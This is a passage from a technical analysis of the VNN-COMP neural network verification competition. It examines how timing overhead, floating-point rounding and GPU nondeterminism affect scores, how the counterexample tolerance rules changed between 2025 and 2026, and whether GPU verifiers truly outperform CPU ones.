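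The argument that users wait only once is weaker for loading a network, because it holds only if they check many properties of the same network. All the VGGNet16 instances in the competition use one network, so a user could load it once, but ACAS Xu has only about four instances per network. Another 2022 benchmark, which tested whether an image classifier was robust to uneven brightness, used a separate network for every image, so a user with similar tasks would have to load a new network each time, even if the verifier stayed open.

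It is therefore reasonable to leave out program startup when comparing methods, or when comparing tools for users with many instances. Loading should count once for each network, because any user with a new network has to do it. Conversion can also be part of the method, for example when a verifier simplifies the network to make the proof faster. Leaving out the time spent on this would favour verifiers that do the most work in advance.

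### Whether a batch mode would settle the question

The organisers' idea of a batch-processing mode dates back at least to the 2022 report by Müller and colleagues, and Brix and colleagues repeat it a year later. Neither report describes how it would work. The obvious design would be to start each verifier once per benchmark, give it all the instances and measure the total time.

In that design, the organisers would no longer need to estimate the overhead. Startup would count only once, as it does for a user who keeps the program open. On safeNLP, 6 seconds of startup spread over 1,080 instances would add less than 0.006 seconds to each. A verifier could load VGGNet16 once for all instances, but would still have to load each network separately in the benchmark that has a new one per image. If the organisers also timed preparation, a verifier would gain nothing by moving work into it. ERAN's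 problem would disappear too, because the organisers would no longer subtract a startup time measured in one mode from runs in another.

A batch mode would create other difficulties, though. At present, the evaluation software can stop a run that exceeds its limit and start the next one. With a single long run, the verifier would have to enforce the limits itself, or the organisers would have to replace them with one limit for the whole benchmark. A total limit would let a verifier abandon hard instances quickly and spend the time on others, which is useful but different from solving each instance within a fixed time. A crash could also prevent a verifier from attempting its remaining instances unless the organisers restarted it, which would add startup time again.

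The mode would also change what the competition measures. A verifier that receives all the instances together could reuse bounds from one property on the next, or work on several instances at once, so the results would be closer to a measure of throughput. These gains would vary with the verifier and the hardware, so rankings could change for reasons unrelated to startup.

A batch mode would therefore settle how to count startup for users with many instances, but for an engineer who checks one network at a time, the right measure is still the time of a single run from a fresh start. The organisers could serve both without changing the scoring by having each verifier record when it finishes starting up, when it finishes loading the network and when it reaches an answer. Readers could then add up the stages that apply to them. Each verifier would record its own times, but the evaluation software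 could at least check that the stages add up to the total it measured.

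## How rounding and GPU nondeterminism change results

A verifier can give different answers to the same instance on two machines, and occasionally in two runs on one machine, because computers round almost every result they calculate. The numerical differences are usually tiny, but they matter in a competition because they can turn a correct answer into a wrong one or push a run past its time limit.

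### Three numbers and two sums

Floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format has 24 binary digits and the 64-bit format has 53, which PyTorch's documentation gives as about 7 and 16 decimal digits. Adding the numbers 16,777,216 (which is 2²⁴), 1 and −16,777,216 in the 32-bit format gives a result that depends on the order:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

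(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

From 16,777,216 upwards, the 32-bit format can represent only even numbers, so the first sum rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216 and loses the 1. In the 64-bit format both orders give 1, but the same rounding happens with 2⁵³. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses sums of this kind to show how much a network's behaviour can depend on the machine that runs it.

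Ordinary networks seldom add numbers of such different sizes, so changing the order usually affects only the last digit or two. Icey reports a typical case in *cublasSdot_v2() gives different results when running on different GPU types*, a thread on NVIDIA's user forum. The same program multiplied the same two lists of 32-bit numbers and added up the products on two types of GPU, and the totals differed by about 0.000015 or 0.000031. A neuron with 1,000 inputs does the same kind of calculation, and the next layer uses its result.

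### Why the order changes

A GPU adds a long list of numbers by splitting it among many threads and then combining their subtotals. In some routines, each thread adds its subtotal to a shared total with an atomic addition, which no other thread can interrupt. This prevents the threads from overwriting each other's work, but the order of the additions can still vary from run to run because each thread adds its subtotal when it finishes.

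The order of the additions also depends on the kernel, the routine that a library runs on the GPU for a given operation. A library often has several kernels for one operation, and they divide the sum in different ways. PyTorch has an optional setting that times several convolution kernels and keeps the fastest. When two are almost equally fast, a small delay can change which one PyTorch picks, so the next run may use the other.

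Many GPU routines have neither problem and always return identical results on one machine, but their results can still differ between machines. Under NVIDIA's rule for its matrix library cuBLAS, given in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, one version of the library gives identical results on GPUs that have the same architecture and the same number of multiprocessors, the blocks into which a GPU groups its arithmetic units. The rule does not cover different versions. NVIDIA also warns, in the documentation of another matrix library, that the number of threads and the layout of a matrix in memory can change the result. The V100 and the A10G have different architectures, so the same verifier may compute slightly different bounds on the competition's two GPU machines.

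Batch size has a similar effect. According to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Inconsistency between `(A==B).all()` and `A.sum()==B.sum()`*, the library can pick a different algorithm when the input shape changes, and each algorithm may give repeatable results that differ from the other's. In branch and bound, batches shrink as the list of subproblems empties, so the same subproblem could get slightly different bounds in a batch of 400 and a final batch of 30.

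A program that gives the same results on every run can stop doing so after a software update. In *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a user reports that this happened to some models after an upgrade from PyTorch 2.8 to 2.12.

Results can vary on CPUs too. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* states that some routines in Intel's mathematics library give slightly different results depending on the order of internal operations. Timing can also affect CPU verifiers. In Marabou's split-and-conquer mode, a short delay on one core can push part of the task past its time limit, which changes how the program divides the task even without rounding differences.

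### Deterministic modes and their cost

Developers can set PyTorch to use deterministic algorithms with a single command. PyTorch then uses the deterministic version of an operation where one exists, and stops with an error if the operation is known to have none. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* page, deterministic operations are often slower. The slowdown depends on which operations a verifier uses, so its developers would have to measure it.

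Even then, according to the same page, using the same random seeds does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU.

Some operations have stronger guarantees. NVIDIA's CUB library, which provides building blocks for GPU programs, can sum a list of numbers with identical results on different GPUs. It sorts the numbers by size into a fixed number of ranges, three by default, and accumulates them in a fixed structure, so the result doesn't depend on which thread finishes first. On CPUs, Intel offers a strict mode that keeps results identical when the number of threads changes, but only for a limited set of functions, mainly matrix multiplication.

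Deterministic modes help developers find bugs and help others reproduce a result. They do not make the result more accurate, because a deterministic program makes the same rounding errors on every run.

### From the last digit to a different answer

Branch and bound typically gives each unstable ReLU a score and splits the one with the highest score. In the two-neuron network from the start of the discussion of verification, both neurons have inputs between −2 and 2. Scores based on these ranges are tied, so a single rounding error could decide which neuron is split first. The order doesn't matter in that network because it is symmetrical, and the verifier needs three subproblems either way. In a larger network, the choice between two neurons with almost equal scores can greatly change the size of the search tree.

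Suppose one choice leads to 9,000 subproblems and the other to 14,000, and the verifier handles 100 per second. The first run takes 90 seconds and the second takes 140. With the 116-second limit for ACAS Xu, the verifier solves the instance only in the first run. The result is very unlikely to change in this way for an instance that takes two seconds or would take an hour.

Rounding can also move a bound across zero. Suppose a property holds if an output is never negative, and the exact lower bound for a subproblem is 0.0000001. If the verifier computes −0.0000001 instead, it splits the subproblem again and loses some time. The opposite error is more serious. If the exact bound is −0.0000001 and the computed one is positive, the verifier treats the subproblem as proved when it isn't. The property will often be true anyway, since the bound is usually lower than the smallest output the network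 can produce. But if that smallest output is also negative, the verifier reports that a false property is true.

Rounding differences can also invalidate counterexamples. A search by gradient descent often stops at the first input that violates the property, and the violation may be so small that it disappears when another machine evaluates the network. A verifier can keep searching for a larger violation, but some instances may have only small ones.

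Rounding can also push an input outside its permitted range. If the upper limit on a pixel is 0.1, the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.1000000015, which is slightly too large. Counterexamples often lie at the edge of the range, so a verifier has to round such values inwards.

VNN-COMP's scoreboards give one score per verifier, without a range, so they don't show how often rounding and GPU nondeterminism change a competition result. In 2026, SuperSimple finished 15 points ahead of ACT, a GPU verifier from the University of New South Wales. Two instances in the smallest benchmark, which has 12, could be worth almost 17 points, so a gap of this size might disappear in a second run. The organisers could easily check by running a few verifiers five times each on the same machine and counting the instances whose answers change.

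### Two scoreboards in 2025

In 2025, some counterexamples held on one machine but failed on another, which was a new problem for the organisers, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of results. In the first, which decided the official rankings, a counterexample counted only if it broke the property when the organisers evaluated it. The second allowed a tolerance of 0.000001.

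| Verifier | Score, no tolerance | Score, with tolerance | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

The more lenient rule lowers many scores because accepting one verifier's counterexample can make another verifier's proof count as wrong. Suppose verifier A claims to have proved a property and verifier B submits a counterexample that misses by 0.0000005. Without a tolerance, the counterexample fails and A earns 10 points for its proof. With the tolerance, the counterexample counts, so the organisers treat A's proof as wrong and deduct 150 points, a difference of 160 points for A. If the best verifier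 has 1,000 points on that benchmark, A's final score falls by 16.

The published counts fit this explanation exactly. With the tolerance, NeuralSAT had 12 more errors and 12 fewer accepted proofs, and NNV had 19 more errors and 19 fewer accepted proofs. nnenum solved the same 1,596 instances under both rules but passed NNV because NNV lost almost 100 points. α,β-CROWN's counts did not change either, but it gained 33 points because rivals that had been ahead of it on some benchmarks fell behind. This gave it the full 100 points on all 16 benchmarks.

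The number of accepted counterexamples, however, was the same under both rules for every verifier. The report does not explain why, but this suggests that the organisers gave points for borderline counterexamples under either rule, and used the tolerance only to decide whether such a counterexample could overturn another verifier's proof.

SobolBox, which searches for counterexamples by sampling, had 382 more errors with the tolerance. At least 382 instances must therefore have had a counterexample that counted only with the tolerance, so borderline cases were common that year. Some of these counterexamples may have been inputs just outside the permitted range, as in the example of 0.1.

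SobolBox nevertheless lost only 64 points. At 160 points each, 382 errors would subtract 61,120 points before scaling, far more than were available on the benchmarks it entered. The organisers presumably do not let a benchmark score fall below zero, so further errors on a benchmark have no effect once a verifier's score there reaches zero. A verifier can therefore lose more points from a few errors spread over several benchmarks than from hundreds in one.

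### The 2026 rule

Ladner and colleagues explain why the organisers changed the rule for 2026. A tolerance on the constraints changes the verification problem, so a property that is true as written can have a counterexample under the relaxed version. One verifier could then prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed one, and both results would be defensible. Without a tolerance, however, the organisers would reject genuine counterexamples if rounding in their own software made them appear invalid.

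Under the new rule, a counterexample's input must satisfy the original limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on this input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for evaluating networks, on the CPU of the machine the team chose. If the outputs break the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and any claimed proof is wrong. If they fall short of breaking it by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample goes into a separate class. The team is not penalised for a wrong answer, but the counterexample does not invalidate anyone else's proof.

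Under the 2026 rule, verifier A would no longer lose 160 points because of verifier B's counterexample in the earlier example. It is less clear how many points B would earn. Ladner and colleagues first reserve the regular score for exact counterexamples, then write that the separate class received full points. If it did, A and B can still give contradictory answers and both earn 10 points. The rule protects A from a doubtful penalty but doesn't determine which verifier is right.

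A fixed tolerance also suits some networks better than others. Above 1,024, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are more than 0.0001 apart, so the tolerance is smaller than one rounding step. The 2025 tolerance of 0.000001 was smaller than a rounding step for outputs above 16. But in a network whose outputs differ by only a few thousandths, 0.0001 is a noticeable share of the difference. A tolerance that grew with the size of the numbers in the calculation would work more evenly across networks.

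Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference result is itself rounded, and that using fixed software makes verdicts reproducible but still dependent on that software. For many networks, the organisers could avoid rounding. A ReLU network only adds, multiplies and compares, so a program can compute its exact output for one input using fractions. This would be slow for a large network, but the organisers would need it only for borderline counterexamples. It would show whether a counterexample breaks the property as written, though the network might still behave differently when a user runs it with rounding.

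The rule also covers only counterexamples. When a verifier claims a proof, the organisers do not check its arithmetic, and the claim earns 10 points unless another verifier submits a valid counterexample. One idea that Ladner and colleagues list for future competitions is to check claims against the correct answers on benchmarks where those are known in advance.

### What precision costs

A verifier can avoid false proofs by rounding outwards, which means rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. With the three numbers from before, 16,777,216 + 1 becomes a range from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218. Subtracting 16,777,216 leaves a range from 0 to 2, which contains the exact answer, 1. A verifier that rounds this way is floating-point sound, but it runs slower because it has to track two numbers instead of one.

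In 2021, ERAN was the only one of the twelve verifiers whose team claimed sound arithmetic. According to the team's description in the report by Bak and colleagues, ERAN used 64-bit arithmetic, which is up to 16 times slower than 32-bit arithmetic on some GPUs, and needed four times as many operations to round soundly. On those GPUs, ERAN's arithmetic was therefore up to 64 times slower than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

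| Arithmetic | Time on a GPU, relative to ordinary 32-bit | Effect of rounding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit | 1 | can make a proof wrong |
| Ordinary 64-bit | up to 16 | can make a proof wrong, but each error is about 500 million times smaller |
| Sound 64-bit | up to 64 | cannot make a proof wrong, except in steps that use a linear-programming solver |

The other entries in 2021 had weaker guarantees. Four used ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, one used 32-bit, and five could use either, depending on the network. Marabou used the default settings of its linear-programming solver. ERAN earned the same 10 points per proof as the others and still shared third place.

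How fast a GPU does 64-bit arithmetic, relative to 32-bit, depends heavily on the model. The V100, designed for scientific work as well as machine learning, does 64-bit arithmetic at half its 32-bit speed. The A10G does it at one sixty-fourth, because it has only two 64-bit units for every 128 32-bit units. Although the A10G is about twice as fast as the V100 in 32-bit arithmetic, the V100 is about 16 times as fast in 64-bit.

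If arithmetic were the only limit, a verifier on the A10G would run 64 times slower with 64-bit numbers and about 256 times slower with ERAN's sound rounding. The real slowdown should be smaller, since verifiers also spend time moving data and running code on the CPU. But 64-bit numbers take twice the memory, so half as many subproblems fit in a batch.

On a CPU, 64-bit arithmetic typically takes at most about twice as long as 32-bit. A rule requiring 64-bit arithmetic would therefore slow GPU verifiers far more than CPU verifiers, especially now that every GPU team uses the A10G. The present rules can instead favor GPU verifiers, because one that uses fast 32-bit arithmetic competes on equal terms with a CPU verifier that has spent part of its time on a stronger guarantee.

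PyRAT's claim of floating-point soundness holds only on a CPU. In 2026 it used a GPU machine, where it could still run some tasks on the CPU. But its team writes that it uses fast GPU computation on larger ReLU networks, so some of its 1,586 proofs that year probably lack the guarantee. The published results don't identify which ones.

α,β-CROWN, the strongest GPU verifier, has had few visible errors even though it uses ordinary arithmetic. Szász and colleagues examined its code and report that it ignores rounding errors completely. It had no errors on either scoreboard in 2025, and in 2026 it had one error and 3,164 solved instances. These results are reassuring but incomplete evidence, because a false proof usually comes to light only if another verifier finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench, which α,β-CROWN's own team proposed, tests for false proofs directly. Every instance in it has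 a counterexample that is hard to find, so any claimed proof is wrong.

### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Even a soundly rounded proof is usually about the network computed in exact arithmetic. Users run the network with rounded arithmetic, on a particular machine and in a particular order of operations. Szász and colleagues call a verifier practically sound if its proofs also hold for the network as users run it, and they show that ordinary outward rounding is not enough to guarantee this.

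In the example with three numbers, a verifier that computes (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 makes no rounding error, so its range contains only 1. A machine that adds the numbers in the other order when it runs the network gets 0, which is outside that range. The verifier's answer is therefore correct for the network in exact arithmetic but wrong for the network as this machine runs it.

To test whether this could matter, Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently when the rounding changes. They started with a classifier of handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above, whose result depends on the machine's arithmetic and not on the image. The classifier works normally if the sum comes out one way, but if it comes out the other way, extra connections shift the outputs by one position and almost every answer is wrong.

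They ran one of these networks with two machine-learning libraries, PyTorch and Flux, on a CPU and a GPU, and with one or ten images at a time. Its accuracy was:

| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

One network running in PyTorch on the GPU was almost always wrong with a batch of one image but almost always right with a batch of ten. Another network worked in only one of the two precisions, 32-bit or 64-bit.

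Szász and colleagues then tested eight verification methods, including two from α,β-CROWN and four from ERAN, on the altered networks, using 100 images. All eight detected the altered behaviour in the network from the table, but none detected it in the networks that react to precision. For those networks, most methods reported that 97 of the 100 images were safe, the same as for the original classifier. Every method also missed the altered behaviour in a further network, where it appears only under a very unusual order of addition. The failures include DeepPoly and DeepZ, which run on a CPU with sound 64-bit rounding, so choosing a careful CPU verifier over a fast GPU verifier does not remove this problem.

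These results describe a worst case. Szász and colleagues admit that the added neurons' enormous weights are easy to spot, but they suggest ways to hide them. None of their test machines triggered the network that depends on a very unusual order of operations. In an ordinary network, a different order changes only the last digits of the result, so it could invalidate a proof only when the property holds by a tiny margin. The risk is greater for someone verifying a network from a supplier they don't trust.

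Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier could use the same order of operations and precision as the machine that will run the network, if that machine is deterministic, but they do not offer a practically sound verifier. They suspect that finding the worst possible order of operations is computationally very hard in general.

A verifier may not need to find the worst order, however. A standard result in numerical analysis shows that the error of a sum of n numbers, added in any order, is at most (n − 1) × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. A verifier could widen the range of each sum by this amount, which for 1,000 numbers is about 0.006% of the sum of their absolute values. The allowance would grow through the layers, so the method might fail to verify properties with small margins, but it would cover a GPU that adds in a different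 order on every run.

### Different guarantees in one ranking

VNN-COMP rewards counterexamples and proofs equally, but only counterexamples are easy to check. Anyone can run the network on a counterexample, whether a verifier found it with 32-bit arithmetic on a GPU or by sampling on a CPU. All verifiers can therefore compete fairly in finding counterexamples, apart from the borderline cases.

Claims that a property holds are harder to rank, because they do not all mean the same thing. SobolBox returns "unsat" when its samples and searches find no violation, and its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound. In the official 2025 results, the organisers credited SobolBox with 1,122 "unsat" results and PyRAT, whose team claimed floating-point soundness, with 1,074 proofs. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

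The penalty discourages guessing less than it seems to. A verifier that guesses that a property holds gains 10 points if no one refutes the guess and loses 150 if someone does, so guessing raises its score on average if fewer than 1 in 16 guesses are refuted. In the official 2025 results, SobolBox had 55 errors and 1,122 accepted answers, or about 1 error in every 21 answers.

The organisers could keep one ranking and label each claimed proof as statistical, computed with ordinary rounding, or soundly rounded. If they made a separate ranking for each level of guarantee, some rankings would have very few verifiers. With labels, an engineer choosing between two designs may accept ordinary rounding, while someone certifying an aircraft system could count only the soundly rounded proofs.

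In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to submit proofs that another program can check. This would suit GPU verifiers because any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound in CROWN. A verifier could search for good slopes and splits with fast 32-bit arithmetic, and a checker could then recompute only the final bounds with sound rounding. On a V100, one sound pass should take roughly as long as eight ordinary ones, and Xu and colleagues' verifier already took up to ten optimisation steps per subproblem. On an A10G the same pass could take far longer, so it might be better to run the checker on a CPU.

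## What the competition results show about hardware

The VNN-COMP ranking alone does not show how much a GPU helped. This is easier to judge by comparing entries that share a machine, a method or a team, especially on individual benchmarks.

### A CPU verifier in second place

In 2021, strong verifiers competed on both GPU and CPU machines. The table uses the scores calculated with separate startup times for ERAN's two modes. The last column divides each verifier's score by the number of scored benchmarks it entered.

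| Verifier | Machine | Score | Scored benchmarks entered | Average per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 779.7 | 8 | 97.5 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 705.0 | 8 | 88.1 |
| ERAN | GPU | 643.4 | 8 | 80.4 |
| OVAL | GPU | 581.8 | 7 | 83.1 |
| Marabou | CPU | 339.0 | 7 | 48.4 |
| Debona | CPU | 201.9 | 4 | 50.5 |
| Venus | CPU | 189.2 | 3 | 63.1 |
| nnenum | CPU | 184.6 | 3 | 61.5 |

The three GPU verifiers averaged 668 points and the nine CPU verifiers averaged 197. Bak and colleagues note that GPU tools generally did better, but so did tools that could handle many benchmarks, and these were largely the same tools. On average, the GPU verifiers entered 8.7 of the nine benchmarks, one of which was unscored, and the CPU verifiers entered 4.6. The CPU group included RPM, which entered only ACAS Xu, and DNNF, which looks for counterexamples and never tries to prove anything.

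VeriNet could use a GPU but ran without one that year, and it still solved at least as many instances as ERAN on each of the nine benchmarks. A good bound propagation verifier could therefore beat a GPU verifier without using a GPU. ERAN used slower, sound arithmetic and ran on the GPU machine, which had a weak CPU, so the result does not show that CPUs are better.

VeriNet's method also resembled that of the winner, α,β-CROWN. VeriNet used a form of bound propagation with branch and bound, plus a linear-programming solver. Over the nine benchmarks, it solved 717 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 766, a difference of about 6%.

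Even this difference is hard to credit to the GPU. Of the 49 extra instances that α,β-CROWN solved, 22 came from two benchmarks of fairly small, fully connected networks, with 200 or 256 neurons per layer. On both, α,β-CROWN used Gurobi on the CPU to tighten its bounds, so Gurobi may have contributed as much to the extra proofs as the V100 did.

Debona's results give an idea of how much software alone can matter. Debona was a modified copy of an earlier VeriNet and also ran on a CPU, but it used different linear bounds. It solved 59 instances to VeriNet's 60 on one of the benchmarks with small networks, but 126 to VeriNet's 185 on ACAS Xu. The gap on ACAS Xu is larger than the one between VeriNet and α,β-CROWN over the whole competition.

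### ACAS Xu and the residual networks

Four verifiers each solved 185 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances in 2021. VeriNet and nnenum ran on CPUs, while α,β-CROWN and OVAL ran on GPUs. Each proved 138 properties and found 47 counterexamples, though they may not have all missed the same instance.

nnenum was the fastest, or tied for fastest, on 155 instances, and α,β-CROWN on 67. This gave nnenum 1,910 points on the benchmark and α,β-CROWN 1,732. The whole difference came from the time bonus, so under the current rules they would have tied. ACAS Xu networks are too small to keep a GPU busy on easy instances.

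By 2026 the order had partly reversed. Ladner and colleagues list corrected times for individual instances, including these (in seconds):

| Instance number | nnenum (CPU) | α,β-CROWN (GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 93 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| 43 | 61.5 | 2.26 |
| 65 | 67.0 | 12.9 |
| 73 | 67.9 | 3.87 |

nnenum was still faster on many easy instances, but α,β-CROWN was far ahead on some harder ones. Judging by the order of the networks and properties, number 73 is the same instance that Bak and colleagues used to illustrate the 2021 scoring. nnenum then took 6.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 64.8. Over five years α,β-CROWN became about 17 times as fast on this instance, while nnenum became about 10 times slower.

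New code or different settings must account for most of these changes, since α,β-CROWN's new GPU is far less than 17 times as fast as its old one, and nnenum's new machine has more virtual CPUs than before. A reader who saw only the 2021 times could have concluded that CPUs suit this instance better, which is the opposite of what the 2026 times alone would suggest.

A GPU should have a bigger advantage on larger networks. The 2021 residual network benchmark had 72 instances on two image classifiers in which some connections skip layers, one with 6,244 ReLUs and the other with 14,436. α,β-CROWN proved 58 instances, VeriNet 48, ERAN 43 and Marabou 39, and no other verifier scored.

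These results fit the idea that GPUs help on larger networks, except that VeriNet beat ERAN. α,β-CROWN won because it proved ten more properties than VeriNet within the five-minute limit, not because it was faster on the easier instances. It was fastest or tied on only 12 of the instances it solved, compared with 29 for VeriNet and 36 for ERAN. A GPU could have helped it get through more subproblems in the time limit, but tighter bounds or better choices of what to split could also explain the lead. The α,β-CROWN team had also proposed the benchmark, so it probably knew these networks well.

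### Marabou's years on a CPU

Marabou's results are the main evidence of how constraint solving performs on CPUs. In 2021 Marabou solved 183 ACAS Xu instances, two fewer than the leaders, and came fifth overall. All 26 of its wrong answers were on one benchmark of networks with pooling layers, and the penalties reduced its score there to zero. Without them, its 34 correct answers on that benchmark would have been worth about 48 points.

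In 2022 Marabou, the best-known SMT-based verifier, kept up with the GPU verifiers on most of the small control networks. It continued to compete on CPUs until 2024 but does not appear in the 2025 or 2026 results, so the GPU verifiers' success in those two years is weak evidence of how they compare with Marabou.

### Rank and machine in 2025

The official 2025 ranking looks less one-sided with the machines beside it:

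| Verifier | Machine | Score | Benchmarks entered | Average per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 1,566.9 | 16 | 97.9 |
| NeuralSAT | GPU | 1,430.2 | 16 | 89.4 |
| PyRAT | CPU | 1,228.4 | 15 | 81.9 |
| CORA | GPU | 987.2 | 14 | 70.5 |
| NNV | GPU | 796.4 | 15 | 53.1 |
| nnenum | CPU | 740.3 | 11 | 67.3 |
| SobolBox | CPU | 593.3 | 9 | 65.9 |

PyRAT came third, ahead of two verifiers that ran on GPU machines. Its team mentions "fast GPU computation" in its description of the program, but Kaulen and colleagues list PyRAT on a machine without a GPU. If that entry is correct, the team must be describing a capability that PyRAT didn't use in the competition. The organisers' log files could show whether it used a GPU.

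The most informative comparison is between PyRAT and CORA, because both rely on zonotopes, many-sided shapes that enclose all the values a layer can produce. CORA pushed these shapes through the network in batches on a GPU, while PyRAT apparently used only CPU cores. PyRAT solved 2,092 instances, compared with CORA's 1,872. The two programs differ in many other ways, but using a GPU was not enough to put CORA ahead.

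Dividing a verifier's total score by the number of benchmarks it entered helps separate coverage from performance. nnenum scored 56 points less than NNV in total, partly because nnenum did not enter some benchmarks, but its average was 14 points higher. nnenum mainly handles ReLU networks, and running it on a GPU would not have let it enter benchmarks with unsupported layers.

The average is biased too, in favor of verifiers that enter only the benchmarks they are good at. SobolBox's 65.9 is not comparable with the rest, because many of its points came from claiming without proof that a property holds. Even so, the same two GPU verifiers take the top two places on both the total and the average, and PyRAT is third on both.

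PyRAT moved to a GPU machine in 2026 and came third again. Its score was 78% of the winner's in 2025 and 77% in 2026, but too much else had changed to infer much about the GPU's effect from these figures.

### Where CPU verifiers kept up in 2026

The top eight verifiers in 2026 all ran on GPU machines. SuperSimple, in ninth place, was the best verifier that ran on a CPU machine. It solved 46% of the instances in the regular track, while α,β-CROWN solved 94%. Over half of SuperSimple's total came from safeNLP, the large sentence-classification benchmark. Without that benchmark, SuperSimple solved 32% and α,β-CROWN solved 91%.

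The next table gives the number of instances each verifier solved on ten of the 24 benchmarks. A dash means the verifier is not in the published results for that benchmark, either because it did not enter or because it solved nothing.

| Benchmark | Instances | Best verifier on a GPU machine | nnenum (CPU) | SuperSimple (CPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 183 | 92 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 62 | 62 | – |
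| Approximated controllers (LinearizeNN) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| Malware classification | 150 | 150 | 87 | 149 |
| CORA team's image classifiers | 180 | 152 | 22 | 147 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 1,080 | 841 | 823 |
| Database and network systems (NN4Sys) | 194 | 194 | 22 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 160 | – | 33 |
| TinyImageNet images | 200 | 178 | – | 35 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 18 | – | – |

On the first five benchmarks, nnenum or SuperSimple came within 5% of the best GPU result. SobolBox also matched the leaders on LinearizeNN and one other benchmark, though without proofs. On the remaining benchmarks in the regular track, nnenum and SuperSimple were further behind, and on several they solved nothing.

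Some of the poor CPU results had causes other than the hardware. On the CORA team's classifiers, nnenum proved 21 properties, close to the best verifier's 25, but found only one counterexample. SuperSimple found 126 on the same type of machine, so nnenum must have lacked a good search for counterexamples on these networks.

SuperSimple is useful for this comparison because it computes bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN but never splits an instance. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007) but only 27% as many proofs (544 against 1,982). A gradient-based search on a CPU was evidently enough to find most of the counterexamples. On malware classification, where simple bounds usually suffice, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so the lack of a GPU made almost no difference there.

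On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, SuperSimple found all 33 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, but proved none of the 127 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. The benchmark's designers had removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, and plain CROWN is one of SuperSimple's two methods of proof. The other, CROWN with optimised slopes, may have been too slow on the CPU or may have given bounds that were too loose. The result does not distinguish between these explanations, so it is not strong evidence of an advantage for GPUs.

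Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University worked on both nnenum, which came eleventh on a CPU machine, and Vibecheck, which came second on a GPU machine. Vibecheck solved 1,730 more instances than nnenum. Of that difference, 757 instances came from the twelve benchmarks where both solved something, and the other 973 (56%) came from benchmarks where nnenum solved nothing. Some of those benchmarks may have been too large for nnenum's method on a CPU, and others may have used layers it didn't support.

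Vibecheck and nnenum share developers, but they differ in method and development history as well as hardware. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, a MILP solver and branch and bound on the GPU. Its team created it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, whereas nnenum dates back to at least 2020.

nnenum's own results also vary on a fixed type of machine. In 2025 it solved 1,596 instances on the m5.16xlarge with no errors. In 2026 it solved 1,378 with 58 errors, although there were eight more benchmarks. Of those errors, 54 were on safeNLP, where they cut its score from about 78 points to 3.

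### Do the best verifiers converge on GPUs?

Kaulen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the best tools "seem to converge" on GPU-enabled linear bound propagation with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues repeated the conclusion a year later without the qualifier "seem". The conclusion describes the winner accurately and fits most of the leading verifiers reasonably well. Evaluating it as a claim about what makes a verifier good requires examining GPU use, linear bound propagation, and branch and bound separately.

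There is fairly strong evidence that bound propagation with branch and bound works well. The top two verifiers in 2021 used it on different kinds of machine, and most of the leaders since then have used some version of it. But the leaders' methods vary more than this suggests. PyRAT relies on zonotopes, NeuralSAT embeds its bounds in a search borrowed from SMT solvers, and Vibecheck uses several methods at once.

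The evidence for the GPU is weaker, partly because few strong CPU verifiers remain in the competition. Of the three entries on CPU machines in 2026, only nnenum could both prove properties and split hard instances. VeriNet and Marabou did not take part, and PyRAT no longer ran on a CPU machine. The 2026 ranking therefore cannot show that a leading CPU verifier would lose.

The results show that a GPU and a suitable method are not enough for a high score. Bright runs established bound propagation techniques with branch and bound on a GPU but came seventh, partly because it supports fewer kinds of network. ACT also uses branch and bound and can run in parallel on a GPU, yet it solved 1,558 instances, only seven more than SuperSimple solved on a CPU. Agate ran on the same kind of GPU machine and scored zero.

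NNV came fifth, although only its probabilistic method uses the GPU. The published results do not show which method produced each of its 1,028 claimed proofs, so its rank could be due to its CPU methods, its GPU method or both.

The best evidence for GPUs comes from the large image networks. Only four verifiers solved any VGGNet16 instances in 2026, and all four ran on GPU machines. This could mean that GPUs help most on large networks, or that teams with GPUs put more effort into those networks.

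### What differs besides the hardware

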